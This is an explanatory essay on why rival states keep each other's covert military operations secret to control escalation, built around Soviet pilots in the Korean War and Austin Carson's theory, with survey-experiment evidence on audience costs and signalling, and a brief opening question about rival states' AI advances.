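# Why rival states keep each other's secrets to control escalation, and whether AI powers would

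## Soviet pilots in the Korean War and the puzzle of shared silence

In several twentieth-century wars, rival states discovered each other's secret military operations and then helped to keep them secret. The leading case is the Korean War. Between November 1950 and July 1953, Soviet fighter pilots fought American pilots over North Korea, although the two countries were officially at peace. Moscow denied that its airmen were in combat. Washington had good evidence that they were by March 1951 but kept it from the public, and both governments stayed silent for decades after the fighting stopped.

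The political scientist Austin Carson, who built the main theory of this behaviour, argues that rivals stay quiet about each other's secret operations because publicity would make it harder for either of them to hold back. The argument may also apply to artificial intelligence (AI). A government may learn of a rival's advance in AI before the rival announces it, and would then have to decide whether to make the news public. Whether it would stay quiet, as Washington did in 1951, depends on why Washington did so.

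### The hidden air war

The war began in June 1950, when North Korea invaded the South. American-led forces under the United Nations (UN) flag drove the invaders back, and by the autumn they were nearing the Yalu River, North Korea's border with China. China then sent in troops, whom it called volunteers. The Soviet Union, which armed both of its communist allies, sent fighter units with the MiG-15, a new jet that outclassed most American aircraft in the war.

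In a report to the Soviet Air Forces (1953), the commander of the 64th Fighter Aviation Corps, which controlled these units, wrote that his pilots' first task was to protect the industrial centres of northeast China and the rear of the Chinese and North Korean armies: the Yalu bridges, the airfields around the Manchurian town of Antung, and a hydroelectric station. Until June 1951 he could send up no more than about 60 crews, because airfields near the border were scarce and his units were also retraining Chinese and Korean pilots. A new airfield then let him send up 120 to 150.

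Moscow tried to disguise its involvement. The MiGs carried Chinese or North Korean markings, and the pilots wore Chinese uniforms and carried Chinese papers. They also had orders to speak only Korean phrases over the radio, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Soviet Pilots Over MiG Alley*. Commanders dropped that rule after the first battles because pilots could not warn their wingmen in a dogfight using a list of phrases.

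The limits on where the pilots could fly held up better. Their commanders kept them away from the front line and the open sea, where UN forces might capture a pilot who bailed out. Markings and uniforms could mislead a distant observer, and Moscow could dismiss a voice on the radio as an enemy invention, but a captured Soviet officer would have been much harder to explain away. According to the corps commander, the zone of operations at first ended at the Yalu and the coast, and later reached up to 75 kilometres into North Korea to cover supply routes there.

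American analysts began to predict Soviet behaviour from Moscow's need to hide its involvement. In June 1952 they thought Moscow was unlikely to put ground units at the front, since this would raise the danger that someone could prove Soviet involvement. Six months earlier, the CIA (1951) had passed on a report that Soviet units in Korea had orders to pull back into Manchuria. Its analysts suggested that, if the report was true, Moscow might be preparing for an armistice by protecting the identity of "covert participants" from the inspections that would follow.

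### What Washington knew

The United States detected the Soviet pilots mainly by intercepting radio traffic. In January 1951 American intercept stations noticed a network of Soviet-controlled radio stations in North Korea and Manchuria communicating with aircraft. On 30 March the CIA (1951) circulated a finding by the Air Force Security Service, the US Air Force's eavesdropping branch. Its operators had heard fighters and ground radar controllers speaking excellent Russian, with an urgency quite unlike that of training. CIA analysts had suspected this for some time and called the intercepts the "first acceptable evidence" that Soviet pilots were flying at least some of the enemy's planes. In the same item, they told policymakers that the Soviet Union would probably limit itself to protecting Chinese and North Korean supply lines.

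After that, American pilots heard Russian over their radios during combat and reported seeing MiG pilots who did not look Asian. They also found some opponents far more skilled than others, and nicknamed the good ones "honchos", from the Japanese for "boss". Among airmen the Soviet presence became what the museum calls an open secret, something that many people know but the responsible government does not acknowledge.

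On 1 January, the CIA (1952) reported that Moscow still avoided public association with the communist cause in Korea, beyond limited diplomatic and propaganda support, while its covert participation had grown considerably over the previous summer and autumn. On 19 July, the CIA (1952) reported the results of an air force analysis of the enemy's ground-control radio traffic from March to May. Soviet pilots had flown at least 75 percent of the MiG-15s that engaged in combat over North Korea. Chinese pilots had flown about 10 percent, and the analysts could not identify the pilots of the rest. For much of that spring, the Chinese had flown only to make a show of force, without engaging.

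Nine days later the heads of the US intelligence agencies agreed on a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment, which went to the president, cabinet-level officials and the National Security Council. The estimate, the State Department's *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea*, cited indications that Soviet participation was so extensive that "a de facto air war" existed between the UN and the Soviet Union. It said it was unclear how much of the enemy's growing skill in the air was due to Chinese pilots and how much to Soviet ones. But the president's advisers now had a written report of Soviet involvement, which had earlier been a rumour from the squadrons.

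### The numbers, and when they came out

Published figures for the Soviet effort measure different things. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019), a review of Carson's book, uses US intelligence memos from late 1951 and early 1952 to put the number of Russians involved in the war at as many as 30,000, with more than 150 aircraft on daily combat missions. That figure covers people present at one time, most of whom never flew. An American tally from September 1951, which analysts could not verify, had listed 15,400 Soviet personnel in Korea, including 6,000 in antiaircraft divisions and 2,000 military advisers. The estimate of 30,000 looks about right, since Russian historians put the air corps alone at some 26,000 people in 1952.

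Totals for the whole war are much larger, at around 70,000, because Moscow rotated entire divisions through the theatre. Twelve fighter divisions passed through the corps in under three years.

The corps commander reported that his fighters had shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft and that the corps had lost 319 aircraft and 110 pilots. Fighter pilots in every air force overcount their victories, and other estimates of what Soviet pilots shot down go as low as 142. His figures for his own losses deserve more trust, since he had less reason to inflate them. Even by his count, the number of enemy aircraft shot down for each Soviet one lost fell from 7.9 up to January 1952 to 2.2 over 1952 as a whole and 1.9 in 1953. He attributed the 1952 decline largely to a change in targets, since his pilots now met mostly fighters and fewer of the slow bombers they had fought in 1951.

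The exact losses matter little to the puzzle of why both sides stayed silent. Even by the lowest estimate, Soviet pilots destroyed well over a hundred aircraft, and by Moscow's own figures, the other side killed or put out of action 110 Soviet pilots. Neither government could have passed off losses on this scale to its public as a border incident.

The Soviet side of the story was the first to come out in quantity. Some details had appeared in Soviet publications in the 1970s and 1980s, and a fuller account followed in the early 1990s, when former pilots gave interviews and researchers got into the archives (Arbitter 2020, *Book Review*). The American record came out piecemeal. The State Department printed the July 1952 estimate in a documentary volume in 1984. The CIA released the bulletins about the radio intercepts only in 2009 and 2010, around the time it opened more than 1,300 documents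 for the war's sixtieth anniversary in a collection called *Baptism By Fire*. Its own copy of the estimate, *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea* (1952), carries a release stamp from September 2012.

### Some terms

The Soviet air corps was a covert intervention, in which a state gives military help to one side in a war while concealing and not acknowledging its role. The United States was the detector, the state that discovers another state's covert activity. A detector can choose exposure, which means publishing what it has found or confirming what others have reported. American diplomats, for example, could have read the intercepted conversations aloud at the United Nations. The detector can instead choose collusion, which means staying silent about the activity or denying it. As Winter-Levy points out, Carson uses "collusion" mostly for tacit cooperation rather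 than an explicit deal. Each side sees that the other is keeping quiet and goes on doing the same.

Escalation is growth in the scope or scale of a conflict. The MiGs flew from bases on Chinese soil, which American aircraft had orders not to bomb. Lifting that ban would have widened the war's scope. Soviet bombing of South Korean ports would have increased both its scope and its scale. Such steps risked large-scale escalation, a regional or global war among the major powers. Korea stayed a limited war, one in which the major powers involved hold back some of their capabilities. The Hudson Institute's *Secret Wars*, a review of Carson's book, likewise attributes the restraint to outside powers that do not use the full range of their capabilities.

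A state can keep a secret from its rival, or it can join its rival in keeping a secret from others. Soviet secrecy in November 1950 may have been meant to keep the Americans uncertain. By the spring of 1951 the Americans knew, and the people who still didn't were mostly newspaper readers, legislators and voters.

### What the records reveal about Washington's motives

The July 1952 estimate comes closest of the intelligence papers to stating the reasoning. It judged that the Kremlin wanted to avoid a global war over Korea and had sought to limit its own role. It said Soviet leaders almost certainly believed that they could commit more air power to North Korea and Manchuria, "under methods presently employed", without serious risk of expanded hostilities. But it doubted that anyone in the Kremlin believed Soviet-manned aircraft could fly over UN-held territory without a grave risk of global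 war.

So American officials saw a rival that was fighting them but holding back, and they thought a change in how it fought could start a world war. This fits the view that they kept quiet to preserve the arrangement, but it does not prove it. The estimate and the bulletins are assessments of the enemy and contain no proposal or record of a policy on disclosure. Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018), which draws on a wider set of declassified records, is the source for the claim that American leaders actively concealed the clashes to keep the war limited.

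The phrase "methods presently employed" also covers both secrecy, through disguise and denial, and the geographical limits that kept Soviet pilots from attacking UN troops, ports and airfields. A sceptic could say that the limits were the main reason the war stayed contained, and that it would have stayed contained even if everyone had known whose pilots were in the MiGs. The estimate gives no way to separate the effects of the two. They also overlapped in practice, since the ban on flying near the front both restrained the pilots and protected the secret by keeping them from capture.

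Washington may also have kept quiet to protect its sources. The bulletins that reported the intercepts carried codewords that restricted them to readers cleared for such material. If Washington had announced that it was listening to Soviet fighter controllers, the controllers might have changed frequencies or started using codes, which would have hurt American pilots. This was surely a consideration, and it probably explains better than any fear of escalation why the bulletins stayed secret for more than half a century after the armistice. It is a weaker explanation of the wartime silence, because the government could have made the accusation without the intercepts. Its own pilots had seen the faces and heard the Russian.

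### Two explanations that do not fit

Military secrecy is usually explained as a way to keep useful information from the enemy. A state hides its forces to surprise its opponent or to keep it from preparing a defence. Stalin may have had some of this in mind at first. *The Russians in MiG Alley*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, says he probably expected to keep the presence of Soviet aircrews secret, though when it was written the evidence came mostly from pilots, who knew little of high-level planning. Winter-Levy argues nearly the opposite, that Moscow had good reason to assume the Americans would find out.

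It makes little difference which of them is right about 1950, because American intelligence had its evidence by the end of March 1951 and the disguise continued for more than two years after that. Soviet commanders knew that their pilots were shouting to each other in Russian on frequencies the Americans could hear, and that much of the fighting took place at a range where a pilot might see his opponent's face. They can hardly have counted on the Americans not knowing. The account also doesn't explain why the Americans kept quiet. By hiding Soviet forces from its own citizens, the United States gained none of the advantage a state gets from hiding its own forces from an enemy, and it gave up the propaganda victory of proving that Moscow was lying about its part in the war.

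The other familiar explanation, domestic politics, is hard to apply to Korea. Leaders, especially elected ones, may hide a military operation because the public would not accept its costs or would oppose the war altogether. This plausibly explains many covert operations, including some American ones. Stalin, however, faced no voters and controlled what his public read. Truman did face voters, but the operation he hid from them was Soviet, and it is much less clear why a president who feared an antiwar public would conceal an enemy's operation than why he would conceal his own.

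An explanation of the shared silence has to give both governments a reason for it, preferably the same one. A wish to preserve American support for the war would explain only Truman's silence. By 1952 many Americans were tired of the war, and news that they were really fighting the Soviet Union might have strengthened the case for getting out. Someone in Washington may have considered this, but the danger that runs through the July 1952 estimate is escalation, and the public was more likely to respond to reports of Soviet airmen killing Americans by demanding retaliation.

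### Carson's answer

Carson argues that the rivals shared a wish to keep the war from growing out of their control. He first made the argument in the article *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), printed in *International Organization* in 2016, and expanded it in *Secret Wars*. Major powers, he holds, conceal outside involvement in a local war, separately and together, when the danger of unintended escalation is acute. An open intervention publicly challenges the other side's leaders. Domestic hawks, whether in the public or the elite, can rally around it to press for retaliation, and a leader who does nothing looks weak (political scientists call the domestic political penalty for backing down in public "audience costs"). When the intervention stays hidden, those leaders can absorb it, answer it quietly or ignore it. By disguising its pilots, a government also signals to its rival that it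 cares enough to fight but wants the fight contained. A rival that detects the intervention and also wants to avoid a wider war therefore has its own reason to keep the secret, which lets both sides go on competing, and killing each other's airmen, without either having conceded anything.

Part of this comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who set out a theory of tacit bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that adversaries who cannot negotiate openly, or would not trust each other if they did, can still agree on limits. Each tries to guess where the other expects the fighting to stop, and their guesses converge on places that stand out, such as a river or a national border. The line between using no nuclear weapons and using some also stands out, whereas nothing marks off a small number of them from a slightly larger one. The Yalu was such a limit. Both sides knew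 where the line was, and each knew that the other knew, though neither had signed anything.

Limits that rest on shared expectations are fragile, however. Once one side openly crosses a conspicuous line, no one can rely on it to predict where the fighting will end, and there may be no equally obvious place to stop further on. Soviet combat with American forces breached the very conspicuous limit against direct fighting between the superpowers. Carson adds that the effect of a breach depends on who sees it. If only the two governments do, the limit remains intact in public, and they can act as though it still holds.

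For this part of the argument, Carson drew on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described social life as a kind of theatre in which people keep up appearances in front of an audience and relax them backstage. Goffman also noticed how much people help one another keep up appearances. Dinner guests who pretend not to have heard their host's quarrel in the kitchen are protecting the evening as well as the host, and they would do the same for a host they disliked. In Carson's version, the performers are the rival powers and the audience is mainly the public at home. Together they keep up the appearance of a local war between Koreans in which outside powers stay within their accepted roles.

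Carson's doctoral research, completed in 2013 and described in Ohio State University's *Grad Student Spotlight*, already centred on the idea of a backstage for competition between great powers. In E-International Relations' interview *Austin Carson*, he said the dissertation began with the puzzle of why adversaries collude over covert involvement in wars. He wanted to know what both sides could care about enough to cooperate in hiding that involvement, and he eventually concluded that it was unwanted escalation.

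The Korean War is a limited test of the theory because the article that introduced the theory used the war as its evidence, and a theory developed to explain a puzzle will usually fit the case that posed it. The air war does show that rivals can share a secret of this size for years, and fear of escalation gives both sides a motive, whereas the older explanations cover one side at most. A stronger test would use wars in which the theory could have failed, either because a state that discovered a secret had little fear of escalation and should have revealed it, according to the theory, or because the state greatly feared escalation and revealed the secret anyway.

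## Domestic pressure to escalate and how secrecy reduces it

Domestic politics is one of two reasons Carson gives for why publicity makes a limited war harder to control. In his interview with E-International Relations, he traced the habit of silence to the First World War, when leaders saw how easily a regional war could spread and how miscalculation and hawkish pressure at home contributed to that.

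### How publicity leads to escalation

Suppose airmen from one country secretly attack another country's forces, and newspapers in the second country report it. Hawks there demand a response. The country's leader may think restraint wiser, but political opponents can now call it weakness. So the leader orders something visible, perhaps a raid on the airfield the attackers came from. The first country's public sees the raid, and its leader comes under the same pressure to hit back. This can continue even if neither leader wants a bigger war, since each step need only be large enough to satisfy critics at home.

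If an attack stays secret, hawks in the state that detected it never hear of it, so they can't push for retaliation. If that state's response, such as shooting down the intruders where they operate, also stays secret, the attacker's hawks don't learn of any losses to avenge.

The detector's leader also has a selfish reason to protect the attacker's leader, because an opponent under pressure at home is more dangerous. He may have to strike back when he would rather stop. The Hudson Institute review describes silence as a way to avoid stirring up hawkish opinion on both sides. Stalin, for example, had good reason to fear that American voters might push Truman to bomb Chinese airfields.

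The Fashoda crisis shows how news of a rival's act can narrow a leader's choices. In 1898 the British public learned that a French expedition at Fashoda had encroached on Britain's position on the Nile. According to *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011), the public was incensed and demanded strong action, while the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, was inclined to be more flexible. Hard-liners in his cabinet added to the pressure. Salisbury published his uncompromising letters to Paris only after this pressure had built, and publishing them made it even harder for him to give ground. France, whose navy was much weaker, withdrew. If the two sides had been more evenly matched, a French leader might have felt obliged to respond.

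### Audience costs

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, gives the standard account of how backing down hurts a leader. He modelled a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs audience costs, which increase as the public confrontation goes on. Fearon treated these separately from the loss of whatever is in dispute, which is the same whether the leader concedes early or late.

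A simplified version, which leaves out the value of the thing in dispute, shows how this can produce a war that neither side wanted. Suppose war would do a leader an amount of harm *c*, and the penalty for backing down starts at zero and grows by *a* for each week that the confrontation stays public. The leader would rather back down than fight until week *c*/*a*, and would rather fight after that. If *c* is 10 and *a* is 2, the change comes at week five. If both leaders pass this point before either backs down, they go to war, although each would have preferred to concede at the outset.

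In these terms secrecy lowers *a*. With no audience watching, the penalty hardly grows, and backing down may never become worse than war.

Fearon was mainly interested in how audience costs affect bargaining. A leader who makes a threat publicly takes a risk that a bluffer would avoid, so the other side has reason to believe the threat. He expected democracies to do well in crises because their leaders have more to lose at home if they back down. Fearon therefore saw publicity as useful to a leader who means what he says, while Carson treats the same effect as a hazard. The two views are compatible. Publicity makes a threat believable by making retreat painful, and rivals who want to keep a war small each need to be able to retreat.

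### Why a private threat can work

Diplomats have always made threats in private. These can work despite being less credible than public threats, because the leader who receives one can yield without being humiliated at home. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, explained this with a model in which both leaders face a public at home. A public threat is more credible because it makes backing down harder for the leader who made it. It also makes giving in harder for the other leader, whose public has heard the threat and will notice the surrender. Kurizaki showed that these effects can offset each other, so that a private threat of limited credibility is as compelling as a fully credible public one.

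His example is the dispute between the United States and Britain over Alaska's border with Canada, which a tribunal settled largely in Washington's favour in 1903. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, describes states making threats in private to avoid arousing public sentiment in the other country.

The model concerns threats, whereas Carson's theory concerns covert acts and how states that detect them respond. But the model explains why a leader has a stake in the other leader's domestic troubles, which Fearon's account does not. A government that wants its rival to stop, or at least not to hit back harder, does better when the rival's leader can do so without much trouble at home.

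Some evidence suggests that governments take private messages seriously. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018) applied machine learning to more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–1963, comparing public and private statements with the White House's assessments of Soviet resolve. Actions influenced those assessments most, followed by private statements and then public ones. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, a survey experiment with 1,203 US citizens, instead found public threats slightly more effective than private ones, though both made respondents think a country more likely to stand firm. The results may differ because the officials had a whole stream of messages to compare, while the citizens had only a short scenario. Both studies suggest that a government loses little by keeping its threats private.

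### Doubts from the history of crises

Researchers who have looked for audience costs in real crises have mostly failed to find them. Snyder and Borghard reviewed crises since 1945 in which democracies threatened authoritarian states. They found that leaders seldom issue threats clear enough to commit them to acting, and that publics care more about whether a policy is sensible than whether it matches the leader's earlier statements. In no case did a public with dovish views punish a leader for failing to carry out a threat. They classify Suez in 1956 as a case in which a democracy made a clear threat and backed down, and its public did not punish the leader. In the Iran hostage crisis, the public did punish the leader who backed down, but a public that had wanted force all along might have punished him even without a threat.

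The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012). He examined a dozen great-power crises and, according to the encyclopedia entry *Audience cost*, found no evidence of audience costs in them.

Defenders of the theory reply that historians rarely find a leader who was punished for a failed bluff because leaders who expect punishment do not bluff. They can also point to experiments. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026) notes that many of these show citizens disapproving of a leader who backs down. Snyder and Borghard suspect, however, that a survey draws attention to the broken threat in a way that ordinary news coverage does not.

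Carson can accept much of this criticism. Snyder and Borghard use "audience costs" narrowly, for the penalty a leader pays for not carrying out a public threat. Carson's argument requires only a public that resents seeing its country attacked with impunity, and Snyder and Borghard found plenty of evidence that publics care about national honour whether or not a leader has threatened anyone. They found audience costs in only a few cases, where the public was already hawkish and had pressed the leader to make the threat, and Carson's theory is about situations of that kind.

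Snyder and Borghard also find, more awkwardly for his argument, that leaders are good at excuses, such as saying that circumstances have changed or that a minor gesture has fulfilled the threat. They cite an experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz (2009) in which audience costs shrank sharply when a president could point to new information. A president who can make such excuses might also survive the exposure of a rival's covert attack by answering with a protest and a few sanctions. So exposure probably makes restraint politically riskier but not impossible, and leaders may fear hawks more than the hawks' actual power warrants. That fear would still be enough to explain silence, because leaders act on it.

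### Experiments on denied attacks

*Denying the Obvious* (Bloch and McManus 2024) is the best direct test of how a public reacts to deniable attacks. It reports three survey experiments on representative samples of the US public. All respondents read a fictional news report in which warships attacked American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sank two, along with evidence of who had done it. Some then read that the accused government admitted the attack, and the rest read that it denied any involvement. Respondents rated four possible responses (public condemnation, economic sanctions, airstrikes, and war with an invasion), and Bloch and McManus combined the ratings into a scale from 0 to 100.

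In the first experiment, with 954 people, the attacker was Iran and the evidence came from independent observers. Compared with an admission, a denial lowered the desire for escalation by nearly 14 points, support for an airstrike by 22 percent, and support for war by 19 percent. In the second experiment, with 477 people and Qatar as the attacker, the effect was about 50 percent larger. In the third, with 492 people, Bloch and McManus again made Iran the attacker and added eyewitnesses, satellite images, and intelligence from other governments. The effect fell to less than a quarter of its size in the first experiment and was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

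They also estimated why denials worked. Doubt about who was responsible accounted for the largest share of the effect, 32 percent in the first experiment and 60 percent in the second. Reduced worry about America's reputation accounted for 22 and 23 percent. Carson's argument is closer to the reputational explanation, in which an unacknowledged act is less of a public challenge. The experiments support that argument, but much of the calming effect came from doubt about who was responsible, which explains why better evidence weakened the effect.

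Other experiments have had mixed results. Bloch and McManus report that Pischedda and Cheon (2023) asked Americans about an explosion at a NATO base and found that support for an airstrike or war hardly depended on whether Russia claimed or denied responsibility. But Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) found that support for retaliation depended heavily on how certain the respondents' own government said it was about the culprit. That result is most relevant to collusion because it concerns the victim's government, which can calm its public by claiming to be unsure even when it is certain.

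None of these experiments varied whether the respondents' own government had hidden the attack altogether. They may therefore understate what secrecy can do, since a public that doesn't know of an attack can't be angry about it. They may also overstate the effect of secrecy between major powers, which Carson's theory concerns, because Iran and Qatar are far weaker than the United States. Bloch and McManus expect a smaller effect when the attacker is at least as strong as the victim, because many people would then think escalation too damaging even after an open attack. If the publics of major powers already fear war with each other, there is less anger for secrecy to prevent.

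### Looking weak, and getting caught

Jessica Weeks, who studies the domestic politics of war, raised another objection in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard 2020), a set of reviews of Carson's book with his replies. In Carson's account, leaders judge secrecy by its effect on national security, but Weeks points to a large literature in which leaders care most about staying in power. A democratic leader who intervenes in secret has to pretend the country is staying out of a conflict that voters might want it to join. The opposition will then accuse the leader of neglecting the conflict. If the operation leaks, voters may also feel that the leader evaded the checks on executive power, even if they would have supported the policy. Weeks thinks it is unclear that the risk of escalation outweighs these two political risks.

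She adds that American aid to the Afghan rebels from 1980 is the only significant case in the book of a democracy intervening covertly without also running an open campaign. The US public was tired of fighting at the time and unlikely to push its president into a war.

Carson conceded that leaders' motives are more complicated than his theory allows, but guessed that a leader who wants to stay in office very often also has to avoid a regional or world war, and can satisfy hawks with sabre-rattling short of that. He also accepted that covert action can look like inaction, a drawback he had not developed at length. A leader can offset this by also acting in public. Lyndon Johnson, for example, fought openly in Vietnam while keeping American operations in Laos covert. A leader can also tell selected people about the covert action. A closed briefing on a secret cyberattack can show hawkish legislators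 that the president is doing more than it seems. Press coverage of an open secret can have the same effect on a wider audience, though Carson admitted that it weakens control over escalation.

*Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024), which reports two survey experiments, offers some support for this. It argues that remarks by unnamed officials can raise public support for the use of force because people take them as a sign that the policy is succeeding. But to reassure hawks this way, a leader has to tell them something, and each person told could be the source of a damaging leak.

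In *Why So Secretive?* (2020), Myrick ran three survey experiments, each on 1,000 US adults, to test how severely voters punish secrecy when they discover it. Respondents read two stories, one about American help for rebels against a dictator and one about a civil war that threatened to spill over. In one story the government had told the public about its operation, and in the other it had kept the operation completely secret. Respondents rated the government's actions on a seven-point scale before and after learning how the operation ended.

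Before respondents knew the outcome, secrecy lowered their rating of the government by 0.60 points in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second. After they learned the outcome, the drop was only 0.16 and 0.29. In the third experiment, respondents read that the government had kept the secret even though military experts saw no operational advantage in it, and the drop was 0.89 points before the outcome and 0.55 after. Success raised ratings by about 1.2 points in all three experiments, so the public objected to secrecy but minded failure much more.

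The larger penalty is probably the better guide for collusion, because a government that hides a rival's operation cannot claim to be keeping information from the enemy. Myrick (2023), in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, found a similar pattern for diplomacy. Americans accepted secret talks more readily when the talks involved sensitive information or when secrecy made agreement more likely, and less readily when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. A colluding leader is also avoiding criticism at home, but has the better excuse of preventing a war. Neither study tested the effect of that excuse, or how people would react if their government had concealed an enemy's attacks on their own soldiers, which might well make them angrier.

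Weeks's two dangers affect the intervener and the detector differently. An intervener who secretly does what voters want risks looking passive. A detector who keeps quiet has less of this problem, at least for a while, because voters do not know there is anything to respond to. Both leaders risk discovery, which may be the greater danger for the detector because it would reveal both the attack and the cover-up.

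### Hawks or doves

Secrecy also helps leaders who are more warlike than their voters. John Schuessler, another reviewer in Goddard's roundtable, has written about presidents who used deception to bring a reluctant country into war, including Franklin Roosevelt, Johnson and George W. Bush. He asked how that history fits with Carson's account, in which leaders hide things from a belligerent public. He raised the possibility that the public is too dovish in peacetime and too hawkish once a war is on, as the realist writers George Kennan and Hans Morgenthau believed.

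Carson replied that secrecy, like a Swiss army knife, has many uses in politics. A government might conceal civilian deaths from a drone strike to avoid criticism from doves, and the next day conceal a regional power's support for a militia to avoid calls for retaliation. He liked the suggestion that timing matters. His theory covers crises and wars already under way, and he thinks looking restrained is riskiest for leaders early in a war, before the limits on the fighting have settled.

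This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If leaders hide things from both hawks and doves, a historian can't tell from their silence alone which group they feared. Fear of doves can explain even silence about a rival's attacks, a motive that Carson's book plays down, according to the Hudson Institute review. To tell the motives apart, the historian needs to know how officials expected the public to react to the news. It would support Carson if records showed ministers worrying about calls to bomb the enemy's bases, and count against him if they showed worry about calls to bring the troops home.

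Schuessler also doubted that hawks would have so much influence if a large war were as bad for everyone as Carson assumes. Carson answered that the danger is unintended escalation. Hawks can create that danger without calling for a world war, by demanding a single retaliatory raid that may sound proportionate and still provoke a bigger one.

### Autocracies

Carson applies the argument to leaders of every kind, since an autocrat can face hawks in the army or the ruling party. Weeks thinks secrecy is easier for autocrats because they depend less on public support. The insiders they do depend on will know what the government is secretly doing, so those insiders are unlikely to mistake secrecy for weakness. She also suggests that regime type could account for part of the pattern Carson found. If autocrats are more willing to take risks and better able to hide what they do, risky interventions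 will tend to be covert even if nobody is worried about escalation.

In reply, Carson pointed to the range of governments in his cases. Hitler, Brezhnev and Truman all intervened covertly, and both Nazi Germany and American leaders during the Vietnam War colluded in hiding interventions they had detected. This is a fair answer to the claim that only one type of regime uses secrecy, but it does not show that all these leaders feared hawks. Hitler in particular seems unlikely to have been a moderate under public pressure to escalate.

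The insiders' knowledge is also a problem for Carson. If the hawks an autocrat fears are generals and ministers, they will probably hear of a rival's covert attack even if the press doesn't, and press silence will not stop them from demanding revenge. It could still make them less insistent. Bloch and McManus argue that elites care at least as much as the public about insults and the country's reputation, and so should also find an unacknowledged attack easier to let pass than an open one, but they did not test this on elites.

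Autocracies also differ in how much public anger they allow. Some let citizens voice hawkish opinions, and these governments may face a backlash for a weak response, much as an elected government would. A government with firm control of the press can keep the news from most of its citizens even after a rival has published it, so it relies less on the rival's silence to avoid pressure at home. It still has reason to want that silence, because exposure could lead hawks in the rival's country to push for escalation.

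## What a covert act tells a rival, and why denial survives discovery

The second reason for secrecy that Carson gave in Goddard's roundtable can apply whatever the public mood on either side. In a limited war, each side has to guess how far the other means to go, and each tends to assume the worst. Carson argues that a rival who detects a covert intervention can guess more easily.

### Resolve and restraint in one act

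The rival sees that the intervening state risked its own people or money, which is evidence of resolve (the determination to stand firm over an interest). It also sees that the state tried to hide its role, which suggests restraint. Winter-Levy quotes Carson's phrase for this mixture, "moderate resolve and moderate restraint". In 2020, Carson gave the example of clashes between Iran and the United States over the previous year. He thought covert responses to a provocation could look like attempts to calm things down, and open ones like invitations to a wider conflict.

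Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue in *Covert Communication* (2017) that a covert act can carry a message if the rival can understand it and has some reason to believe it. Most work on signalling suggests otherwise. In Fearon's account, publicity makes a threat believable, so a leader who acts in secret gives up that credibility.

Rivals need shared habits of interpretation to understand each other's covert acts. Carson and Yarhi-Milo think governments roughly have these habits, and that they interpret an operation partly by its size. *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich 2018), an article about covert operations that fool nobody, describes an example from Angola in the 1970s. The superpowers secretly aided opposing sides, and each judged the other's commitment by whether its aid was rising or falling.

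The rival also has to receive the message. In the mid-1960s Britain ran covert operations against Egyptian interests in Yemen and against Indonesia. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, knew enough about the Yemen operation to send the people running it a Christmas card. Communication within the Indonesian army was so poor that raids by British special forces did not have the deterrent effect London intended.

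A rival has reason to believe a signal if a bluffing state would have been unwilling to send it. In *Article Review 76*, O'Rourke (2017) lists three features of covert action that make it credible in Carson and Yarhi-Milo's account. Covert operations use up resources that the state can't recover, and they risk escalation by the rival. A leader who intervenes despite strong opposition at home also shows that he will take risks that his domestic opponents would not.

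O'Rourke, who studies covert attempts to overthrow governments, points out that a covert operation is cheaper than an open one, that states often choose it to reduce the chance of escalation, and that a leader who hides an unpopular operation may intend to drop it if the news gets out. So a rival could reasonably take covertness as a sign of weak commitment.

Carson and Yarhi-Milo answer that this depends on what else the state could have done. If open intervention was not a realistic option, the rival will compare the covert act with diplomacy or inaction and see it as resolute.

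An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be determined or half-hearted. A half-hearted rival would intervene covertly half the time and otherwise stay out. A determined one would intervene openly 80 percent of the time and covertly 20 percent. A covert intervention then lowers the estimated chance that the rival is determined from 50 to 29 percent (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5)). Now suppose open intervention would risk a world war, so a determined rival always acts covertly. The same covert intervention then raises the estimate from 50 to 67 percent (1 / (1 + 0.5)).

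The Soviet air campaign in Korea looks like a case where open intervention was too dangerous, but many American covert operations do not. O'Rourke counted 66 covert and 6 overt American attempts at regime change during the Cold War. Fear of a third world war ruled out open force in some of the covert cases, such as those against the Soviet Union and its East European allies. In most covert cases, including Guatemala in 1954 and Chile between 1964 and 1973, Washington could have invaded, and policymakers knew that an invasion was more likely to succeed. They acted covertly because the stakes were too low to justify sending troops. Soviet observers would have had little reason to see such operations as a sign of great resolve.

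She also finds the case studies somewhat circular, because a covert intervention often seems mainly to show that the state was willing to intervene covertly in that dispute. It is harder to see how it could show willingness to do something else, such as fight openly.

Governments can also exaggerate their covert activity. In 1980 the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, refused to deny that MI6, the foreign intelligence service, was sending arms to Afghanistan. He thought a denial would give Moscow less reason to seek a political solution and would expose his government to criticism at home. Cormac and Aldrich note that Britain was in effect hinting at more than it was doing. Such hints are easy to make, so a careful rival would ignore them and count the weapons.

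### Frontstage and backstage

Signalling does not explain why rivals keep treating an operation as secret when both know about it, but Goffman's picture of social life as theatre helps explain it. A waiter may be deferential in the dining room (his frontstage) and mock the customers in the kitchen (his backstage). The other waiters see both but don't tell the diners.

In a limited war, the frontstage is what governments do openly and admit to. The backstage is where they can exceed the accepted limits, seen by each other but not by the public.

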